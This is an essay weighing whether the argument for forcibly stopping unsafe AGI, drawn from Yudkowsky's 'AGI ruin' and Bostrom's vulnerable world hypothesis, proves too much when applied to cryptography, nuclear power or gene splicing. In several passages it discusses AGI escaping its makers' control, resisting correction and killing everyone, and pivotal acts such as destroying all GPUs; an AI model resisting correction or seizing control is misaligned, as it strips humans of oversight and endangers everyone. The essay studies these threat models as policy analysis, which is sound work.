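# Does the Argument for Forcibly Stopping Unsafe AGI Prove Too Much About Other Technologies?

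## The proliferation argument, premise by premise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build it. Some researchers expect an AGI built with present methods to escape its makers' control and kill everyone. Some of them also argue that the ability to build AGI will spread until somebody builds an unsafe one, so whoever is first able to stop the others must do so, by force if necessary. This is the proliferation argument. Critics reply that people could have said the same of nuclear power or strong cryptography, and that the argument therefore proves too much.

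Whether the critics are right depends on what the argument assumes, and its proponents seldom lay out the assumptions in order. Most of these appear in two texts, one about AGI and the other about inventions in general. The second contains little about the dangers of AI.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI ruin* (2022) gives more than forty reasons for expecting AGI to kill everybody. The proliferation argument is in points 4 to 7.

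Point 4 is that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Weaker actors, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, therefore become able to build an AGI over time. He says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. He does not derive this figure, but the argument requires only that the number of capable actors grows. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the outcome, because the weaker ones would keep catching up. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

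In a later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty against AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 100 of the same chips in a little over four years. They warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

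In point 5, Yudkowsky argues that a laboratory can't succeed just by building an AI too weak to hurt anyone. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is also harmless, but making one does nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

He therefore argues in point 6 that someone must perform a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from building an unsafe AGI. Whoever first has a safe AGI would usually perform it, and it has to come while only one or a few actors have AGI. His example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI would build microscopic machines to hunt down every such chip in the world. He says he does not advocate this, because the machines would have to operate in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AGI harder to keep safe than necessary. He also thinks no known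 pivotal act is one that people can respectably propose, so he picked one he could honestly say he didn't support. The example indicates how much power stopping everyone else would take, and he calls it a mild overestimate. He uses it to test methods for making AI safe, by asking whether they could safely yield a system able to do something about as hard as burning all GPUs.

Yudkowsky indicates how difficult it would be to stop other people's work, but he doesn't name the act he has in mind. That makes his conclusion hard to judge, because whether it is right to stop people depends on what the act would do to them.

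Point 7 is that no weak pivotal acts exist. People cannot stop all the other builders unaided, because the others are about as capable and do not want to be stopped. They would need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and such a system is dangerous to run. Part of his evidence is that nobody has managed to name a weak act that would work. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on whether the people searching would have recognised slow political work as an answer.

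*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Point 6 was among the points they disputed most. They agreed that something has to end the period of acute danger, but did not accept that it must be a discrete, unilateral action by a few people. The team was divided on point 4, with three of the four recorded comments marked unclear and one marked mostly disagree. One respondent thought cooperation among Western laboratories alone might be enough, or might at least gain time. Another offered the opposite picture, in which a tiny group wants to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and most of the world would be glad to see it not built.

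*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes the related objection that many institutions acting together could bring the world to the same end state, with no single one carrying out the decisive act. The essay concedes that this would require solving a great many coordination problems, but it argues that one laboratory planning to do everything alone would badly damage relations between laboratories and militaries. None of these critics denies that the capability will spread, but they dispute that only a concentrated use of power can deal with it.

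### Bostrom's version

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn, and Bostrom argues that we have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

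Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An actual bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot, and Bostrom calls that the optimistic scenario. Physicists in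 1933 could not have known beforehand whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make.

From this he generalises to a hypothesis. If technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

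- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

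The residual can matter even if it is tiny. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

He sorts the vulnerabilities into four types. In type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the residual will cause it, as in "easy nukes". In type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, gain both the ability and a reason to do devastating harm, as they would if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker. In type 2b, many actors each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a far worse version of global warming. In type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead with it and wreck civilization by bad luck.

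Yudkowsky's AGI does not fit neatly into any type on the list. It differs from type 1 because its builders need not want to destroy anything. It is closest to a case that Bostrom classifies as type 2a, in which the Manhattan Project's leaders learn that a nuclear test has a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, but go ahead because they fear Hitler will get the bomb first. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen places the danger closer to type 1. He sees the basic danger of superintelligent AI as the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to making other dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself goes out of control.

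Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold by asking what would be terrible enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or strong world government. Civilization might recover from a loss of that size, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true of a technology that could never wipe out humanity. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the devastation comes from hundreds of separate attacks, because no single bomb would be enough.

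His recommendations are more cautious than the thought experiment might suggest. He considers giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require something close to an end to invention everywhere, and the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour narrow restraint. For instance, he thinks people should not work on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly compensate for an easier route to nuclear weapons. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. He thinks a general ability to survive black balls requires extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and he describes a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

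He does not say that humanity ought to build that system, or judge whether the arguments for it outweigh those against. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, saying only that it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two, and writes that he implicitly believed the friendly one for most of his life.

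### The argument in five steps

Put together, the two versions yield an argument with five premises.

1. Spread: the dangerous capability will reach more and weaker actors over time.
2. Ruin: one misuse or accident with the capability is enough to devastate civilization beyond recovery.
3. Defence: protective measures will not keep pace with the capability as it spreads.
4. Last resort: norms, regulation, inspection and treaties will not suffice.
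5. Enforcer: some actor could stop all the others, at a cost lower than that of the catastrophe.

The conclusion is that this actor should forcibly stop the others. The first three premises amount to a forecast that ruin comes sooner or later if nobody intervenes. The last two turn that forecast into a case for force. All five have to be true of the same technology. The enforcer premise is partly moral, since somebody has to decide what counts as a loss and to whom.

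Suppose that *k* actors have the capability and that each independently has a probability *p* of causing ruin in a given year. The chance of getting through the year is then (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for five actors and 36 per cent for fifty. Independence is a simplification, since actors copy one another's methods and mistakes. Type-1 dangers follow this pattern, with a small *p* and an enormous *k*. Yudkowsky instead puts *p* close to 1 for anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful AI with present methods, so a single builder is enough to cause ruin. Spread still matters to him because it explains why a careful laboratory, or a pact among several, cannot prevent ruin by its own good conduct.

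Yudkowsky supplies the spread premise in point 4, the last-resort premise in points 4, 5 and 7, and the enforcer premise in point 6. The ruin premise comes from earlier in his list, where he argues that an unaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity and that nobody would get a second try. He says little about defence separately, presumably because he thinks no defence would work against such an opponent.

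Bostrom gives the fullest case for the last-resort premise. He considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution, and for each he identifies a kind of black ball that it would not stop. He treats defence as a condition: a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and stays open if protection is impossible. He addresses the enforcer premise in a single sentence, noting that one superpower would be enough for his hypothesis if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. His ruin premise is the weaker one already described.

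Others also argue for the defence premise in the case of AI. Scher and colleagues expect at least one AI-enabled technology to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes AI as often favouring the attacker, both in biology and in attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, where operators may leave old software unpatched for years.

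### An act with AGI, or a ban with force behind it

"Forcibly stopping" others covers two different proposals. In *AGI ruin*, the enforcer, which could be a company, uses an AGI. Before anyone else builds an unsafe AGI, the enforcer must build one that is safe enough to use and powerful enough to act across the whole world.

The other proposal relies on states and on weapons they already have. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train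 an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the states within it should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He denied it in notes added over the next two days. He wrote that the strike would be conventional and that the risk was nuclear retaliation by the other side. He still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense. He also argued that force used to uphold a law or treaty differs in kind from unlawful violence, though he granted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that striking a state that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

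Point 4 denied that the world could just decide not to build AGI, but it allowed one exception. The essay is better read as an attempt to bring about that exception than as a retreat from point 4. The cap and the tracking deal with hardware, and lowering the cap over time is meant to offset progress in software.

The enforcer premise requires different things under the two proposals. An act with AGI requires someone to have made AGI safe, at least enough for one enormous task. A ban requires no AGI, but several powerful states must agree, and keep agreeing, that the danger is real. MIRI now favours a ban. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an internationally coordinated halt with a national project in which the United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They rate the national project as high risk for loss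 of control over AI, war and locking in a bad regime, and low risk for misuse. They rate the halt as low risk for all of these except lock-in, which they rate as middling.

### From voluntary pause to attack

Assessing the last-resort premise requires knowing all the measures short of force and what each can achieve.

The mildest option is a voluntary pause, like the six-month one in the open letter. It binds nobody, and *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses the idea, arguing that militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger a pause. Norms among researchers, such as agreeing not to publish certain results, come next. Regulation and licensing are legally binding, but only within one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Export controls on chips reach further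 because they slow foreign developers without needing their consent. Scher and colleagues also estimated that an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up.

The strongest of the milder measures is a treaty with inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's 2025 draft is much more detailed. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have access to the chips and interview researchers. The treaty would also ban certain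 kinds of AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make dangerous training runs possible below the thresholds.

Forcible stopping, meaning sabotage, seizure or attack, begins beyond this point, but the boundary is not sharp. The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that works towards superintelligence, then allows members to escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. A state that never signed would see this as force, whatever the members called it. *Superintelligence Strategy* would instead use sabotage as a standing threat between rivals, so that any state that rushed for dominance through AI could expect the others to disable its project. The airstrike in the TIME essay goes further, and a pivotal act, which would stop everyone at once, goes furthest.

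Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, write that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous.

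## What it means to say the argument proves too much

MIRI's drafters call superintelligence uniquely dangerous, but critics suspect that people could have said the same of many earlier inventions. An argument proves too much when applying its reasoning consistently also leads to a conclusion that is plainly false or unacceptable. *Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either.

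We can try this on the proliferation argument by replacing "AGI" with X in each of its five premises. The conclusion becomes that some actor should forcibly stop everyone else's work on X.

X can be any of the technologies that critics mention. Strong cryptography, which even a government can't break, spreads as easily as any other software. An official in the 1990s could have said that terrorists would use it to plan attacks in secret, that the police couldn't read their messages, and that voluntary restraint would achieve nothing. A biologist in the 1970s could have worried about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, because an engineered germ might escape from any of a growing number of laboratories. Similar arguments are easy to make about nuclear power, which produces trained people and materials that a weapons programme can use, and about the internet,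 which lets a teenager attack computers on another continent. Yet hardly anyone now thinks somebody should have bombed the gene-splicing laboratories or seized every computer with encryption software on it.

The premises don't fit all four equally well. The spread premise fits cryptography almost perfectly, but the ruin premise is much harder to believe there. Still, the critic only has to show that a reasonable person at the time could have found the premises about as plausible as some people now find them for AGI, even if they were false. If so, people who find them plausible today have some reason to distrust their own judgement.

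### How a defender can answer

A defender of the argument may answer that one of its premises is false of the older technology, which is enough to block the substitution. If encryption can't devastate civilization, for example, the argument doesn't imply that anyone should raid the people who wrote it.

Another answer is to accept the conclusion about the older case. Many people would accept it for Bostrom's "easy nukes", including the house searches. Some real cases allow this answer too. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent, so he evidently does not find it absurd to destroy a particular reactor. But stopping nuclear power everywhere is far more drastic, and anyone who gives this answer has to give it for every technology that fits the premises.

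If neither answer works, the argument is unsound. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. The first is that if the argument is valid, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, then at least one premise is false. The second is that if the premises are true, the argument is invalid. The third is only that the premises give the conclusion some support without proving it. One of Mizrahi's examples is Anselm's argument that God must exist, because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being and existing is greater than not existing. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

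Mizrahi reasons that if the form is valid and the island argument has a false premise, then Anselm's argument has one too. This follows only if the matching premises are either both true or both false, which a defender denies by pointing to a difference between the cases. A reader of Alexander's post remarked that the charge of proving too much always rests on an analogy. Another reader noted that even a successful charge shows only that the argument has a flaw somewhere, which people still have to find.

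The proliferation argument does have a formal gap, because its enforcer premise compares the harm of enforcement with the full harm of the catastrophe. This comparison is fair if the first three premises are certain, since the catastrophe is then certain too. Anyone less sure of them should weight the catastrophe's harm by its probability. The premise also omits the benefits that people lose when the technology stops, which belong in the comparison.

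### When a difference is principled

Almost any two technologies differ in some way, so it is easy to find a difference between AGI and gene splicing, but harder to tell a real difference from an excuse. Smid's *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* offers a test, using a toy theory that all bread nourishes. At least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit once died after eating bread. Somebody could rescue the theory by making an exception for the bread in that village that month. This exception is true, but it doesn't explain why the bread killed people. Someone who says that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison, also makes an exception but explains it. Smid calls a solution ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or lacks a good explanation, when it is reasonable to expect both.

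A more popular test asks whether there is independent evidence for the exception. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, argues that this test fails in both directions. In the 1840s two astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. There is no sign that their colleagues thought the idea ad hoc, even before anyone had observed the planet, now called Neptune. Conversely, physicists had complained that the Higgs mechanism, which gives elementary particles their mass, had several arbitrary features, and the discovery of the Higgs particle did not explain them.

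By Smid's standard, "AGI is unlike anything before it" is no better than the exception for one village's bread. It may be true, but it does not identify anything that would make force right. A principled claim would be that an AGI, unlike a reactor, could resist its makers' attempts to correct it. That property is relevant to the ruin premise because people usually limit an accident by stepping in. Anyone who relies on it would also have to accept force against an older technology that had the same property and met the other premises, and refusing would suggest that the property was only an excuse. A principled claim can still be false of AGI.

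### Doubting the danger and doubting the force

Some critics who bring up older technologies dispute that AGI is dangerous. Others accept that it poses some danger but deny that this justifies force. Better evidence of danger might persuade the first group, but it would not be enough for someone who thinks that force would fail or do more harm.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the danger in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They co-founded an AI company, Mechanize (this is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote for MIRI), and are criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book treats an AI's friendly behaviour as weak evidence about its motives, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally treat a coworker's home-made cookies as weak evidence of good motives, since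 the coworker might be planning to poison everyone. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody trained the coworker to seem friendly by repeatedly adjusting their brain, and we know a good deal about what other people usually want.

Their other substitution is better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get only one try at a superintelligence, because a failed one would kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues ask the reader to imagine parents making their children genetically smarter over many generations. The enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people could notice and correct problems at many stages along the way. This is a reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between harmless and unstoppable AI. The comparison is less reassuring about speed, because human generations take decades and new AI models appear months apart.

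Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have written the fullest case against inferring from AI's dangers that it should be restricted. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose spread and effects will follow familiar patterns. The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but doubted that AI would stay within those patterns. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he describes the fear that AI will write better AI, which will in turn write still better AI. Cars changed the world, he observes, but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He concludes that AI is abnormal and implies that governments may have to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

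Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answered him. They agree that people will misuse AI, and they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for the slow changes that businesses need before they can profit from it. Their objection is to "extraordinary" intervention, which they recognise by three marks:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, before the harm has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would do.
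- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan have government restrictions in mind rather than sabotage or a pivotal act. A pivotal act by a company would have all three marks in an extreme form, since the company would be acting against people who had harmed nobody, and no legislature or court would have a say in it.

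They then look at what such measures have required in the past. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb is hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are common knowledge and rivals catch up within months. They also recall that American politicians tried in the 1990s to outlaw bomb-making instructions online and to restrict encryption. The first attempt ended in a much narrower law, and the second in a retreat. They admit that the record is mixed, because terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance that the public accepted.

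Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers have long been far better than unaided people at finding security holes, and anyone can download one. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard defensive tool without any emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attacks on computer systems still did harm, as when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. But they think the remedy was resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which came from measures such as better testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

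Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying that the argument proves too much, though they don't use the phrase. AI will not be the last digital technology with both good and bad uses. If its dangers justify government control over what people may build and publish, the next one's will too, and the exception becomes a permanent power. They also expect the restrictions on AI itself to keep growing, from chip exports to downloadable models and perhaps the movements of researchers, and they ask proponents to say where they would stop. Some proposals do set limits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets five criteria for any intervention, the first of which is to target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and MIRI's draft treaty gives exact thresholds. But Yudkowsky would keep lowering the cap on computing power as algorithms improve, which is the kind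 of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

A proponent of the proliferation argument can accept the whole history of the fuzzer and still hold that AGI is different, because the defence premise was false in the fuzzer's case. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that non-proliferation looks appealing, and possibly even necessary, if future AI is a superintelligence. They do not expect that future, and they doubt that anyone could enforce the policy. Their dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about premises, above all ruin and defence. The worry about escalation is separate and would remain even if AGI turned out to be as dangerous as he thinks.

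*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disputes both the danger and the case for using force. The book emphasizes that companies grow AI systems without understanding them, and the reviewer replies that people have always grown things they did not fully understand, including crops, markets and institutions. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats ignorance as proof of danger, though it does not show that AI is safe. The reviewer adds that enforcing a ban would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

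The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* grants that AI carries immense risks but argues that a treaty would fail. There were five recognised nuclear states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article credits American protection of allies with slowing the spread far more than the treaty did. This is an awkward objection to the proliferation argument, because the last-resort premise is easier to believe if treaties don't work.

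### Whether "technology" is a useful category

Many of these comparisons rest on the idea that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong. Elmore (2023), in *The "technology" bucket error*, argues that this is no basis for a forecast. A bucket error is the mistake of treating separate things as if they were one. Her example is a girl who thinks that being a writer means spelling words correctly, and so can't bear to hear that she has misspelled one. "Technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, and Elmore sees no useful trend in whether technology as a whole is good or bad. People who celebrate technical progress also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have banned or restricted without obviously holding the world back. One could as easily class AI as a "weapon" or an "alien mind", and each label would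 lead to a different forecast. She prefers narrower comparisons for narrower questions, such as using other machine-learning models to predict what a new one will be able to do.

In a comment on Elmore's post, Matthew Barnett agreed that the question can't be settled just by noting that AI is a technology, but he defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override. He compared it to "lying is bad", which is useful even though some lies are justified, because people who follow it look for a strong reason before they lie. He saw no such evidence against AI, because he had found no good argument that catastrophe was the default outcome. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, replied that someone could give AI a 90 per cent chance of turning out wonderfully and still find the other 10 per cent unacceptable, given the stakes and the difficulty of reversing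 course. Barnett agreed that the risk was far too high and said that he supported careful regulation.

By the end they disagreed about little. A rule of thumb about technology describes the usual result, while the case for restraint depends on the worst one, so both can be right. Elmore is right to object when someone infers that AI will be fine because most inventions were. But her objection does not answer the charge that the argument proves too much, because that charge does not depend on any claim about technology in general. The critic checks whether the five premises fit each technology individually.

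### A rule for weighing force

The gap in the argument's form can be closed with a rule. Let *Δp* be the amount by which force lowers the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *B* the benefits that people give up, and *H* the expected harm of enforcing. Then stop a technology by force only if

*Δp* × *L* > *B* + *H*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that enforcement carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that would kill one billion people, so its expected harm is 10 million deaths. A technology whose worst accident would kill one million people can never pass, because even if the accident were certain and force prevented it, the lives saved would be only a tenth of the expected deaths from war. (If the technology could cause many such accidents, *L* has to be their total.) A technology that could kill all eight billion people passes if stopping it cuts the risk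 by more than 0.125 percentage points, ignoring the forgone benefits. If those benefits would have saved 50 million lives, the required cut is six times as large.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in risk needed, ignoring benefits | Cut needed if stopping also forgoes 50 million lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | impossible | impossible |
| 100 million | 10 points | 60 points |
| 1 billion | 1 point | 6 points |
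| 8 billion | 0.125 points | 0.75 points |

So a person can consistently favour force against one technology and oppose it against another. But the larger the potential loss, the smaller the *Δp* needed to justify force, and even a tiny probability of a vast harm could be enough. The estimate of *Δp* therefore needs more support than a frightening story.

*Δp* is also easy to overstate, because force should be compared with the best measure short of force, not with doing nothing. If the risk is 10 per cent, a treaty would cut it to 3 and force would cut it to 2, then the gain from force is one percentage point, not eight. A pivotal act adds the risk that the enforcer's own AGI causes the catastrophe. If that AGI had a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise worked perfectly, it would lower a starting risk of 10 per cent by four points. If its chance of killing everyone were 12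 per cent, it would raise the risk by two points.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past record or precise model to work from. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. With the invented numbers above, guessing that force would cut the risk by 0.01 points leads to the opposite conclusion from guessing 10 points. They also object that *B* and *H* leave out a principle that nobody knows how to quantify, which is that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious objection to force, though people who build a possibly lethal AI also impose something on others that reasonable people could reject.

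The objection about probabilities is strongest when the possible loss is enormous, because a small change in the estimated probability can then reverse the conclusion. It is much weaker when the possible loss is limited. For example, a war expected to kill 10 million people is not worth fighting to prevent an accident that could kill at most one million, however likely the accident is.

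## Harm with a limit and harm without one

The most common reply to the charge that the argument proves too much is that AGI could kill everyone, while a nuclear reactor or a spliced gene could not. If that is right, the ruin premise is true of AGI and false of the others. But this reply is about how far a harm can reach, which is a separate question from whether anyone can undo it.

A harm is bounded if there is a known limit, well short of everybody, on how many people it can affect. A burst dam, for example, can drown only the people downstream. A harm is unbounded if nobody knows of such a limit, usually because it spreads by itself, as an epidemic does. A harm is irreversible if nobody can later restore what was lost. A harm can be irreversible without being unbounded, and vice versa. When a beetle that lives on one island dies out, the loss is permanent, but most people never notice.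 The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but the population recovered over roughly two centuries. A computer worm can reach every vulnerable machine in the world, but the owners can wipe the machines and start again.

The ruin premise requires a harm that is both unbounded and irreversible. Irreversible here means that civilization could not recover, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies. A harm that lacks either property may still be terrible, but it leaves people alive to deal with it and be more careful next time.

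### Scope as the exception

Yudkowsky and Soares give the reply about scale in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they publicly support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the dangers, they would let the customers decide. They even approve of some technology that harms bystanders. London's coal smoke caused a lot of lung cancer, but they think industrialization still left the world better off. They make an exception for AI because of its scope, since they distinguish between gambling with your own life, with the lives of customers or bystanders, and with the whole species. They add that the field is immature and the odds are awful.

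This position is consistent and would pass Smid's test for ad hoc exceptions, because the number of people at risk bears on whether anyone may use force. Burning coal leaves most people alive to object and pass clean-air laws. But the critics do not expect AGI to cause harm without limit. Opponents of earlier technologies also believed that the whole world was at stake, and some still believe this about crops. The exception therefore depends heavily on the remark about the odds.

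In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) tries to identify what is different about AI itself. Ordinary software follows instructions, whereas an AI system learns how to reach a goal, and its makers can't reliably predict what it will do or read its reasons from the billions of numbers inside it. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, since a system with all three would be more like a second species than a tool. People can check whether a system has these properties. Having them is some reason to think the system would be hard to control, though not yet a reason to think losing control of it would be fatal.

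In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states a common safety rule: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote because he thought well-qualified commentators on AI were forgetting this. An airline rightly worries about a fault that would bring down one flight in a million, but tolerates a coffee machine that fails every week. By Price's rule, even a small chance of extinction deserves serious study. Whether it justifies an attack is much less clear, because a war would do far more harm than a study.

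### Staking everything

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, asked in *Should GPT exist?* whether companies should stop building large language models. He constantly thought about the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists were certain that they were saving the world from meltdowns, waste and the bomb, and he had never read of one who felt any doubt. He argues that by making reactors ever more expensive, they forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels and so helped to bring about the climate crisis. He adds that global warming may turn out to have prevented an ice age, in which case the activists will have saved civilization. He takes reversals like these as a reason to distrust anyone's detailed account of the coming decades, whether hopeful or grim.

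Aaronson does not claim that AI is safe, and he grants that nothing else is relevant if AI is likely to wipe out humanity. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 0.02. A 2 per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is a great many to accept in exchange for knowledge, and most of those eight billion people have not agreed to the risk.

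He also asks whether wonder should outweigh fear until AI does at least a small fraction, say 0.001 per cent, of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Waiting is sensible when the harm is bounded, because people can see it growing, but it doesn't help if the first serious accident kills everybody.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the post about atheism and Bigfoot, answered Aaronson soon afterwards in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts Aaronson's history of nuclear power and thinks that technology in general is a great bet. But he argues that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means doing so.

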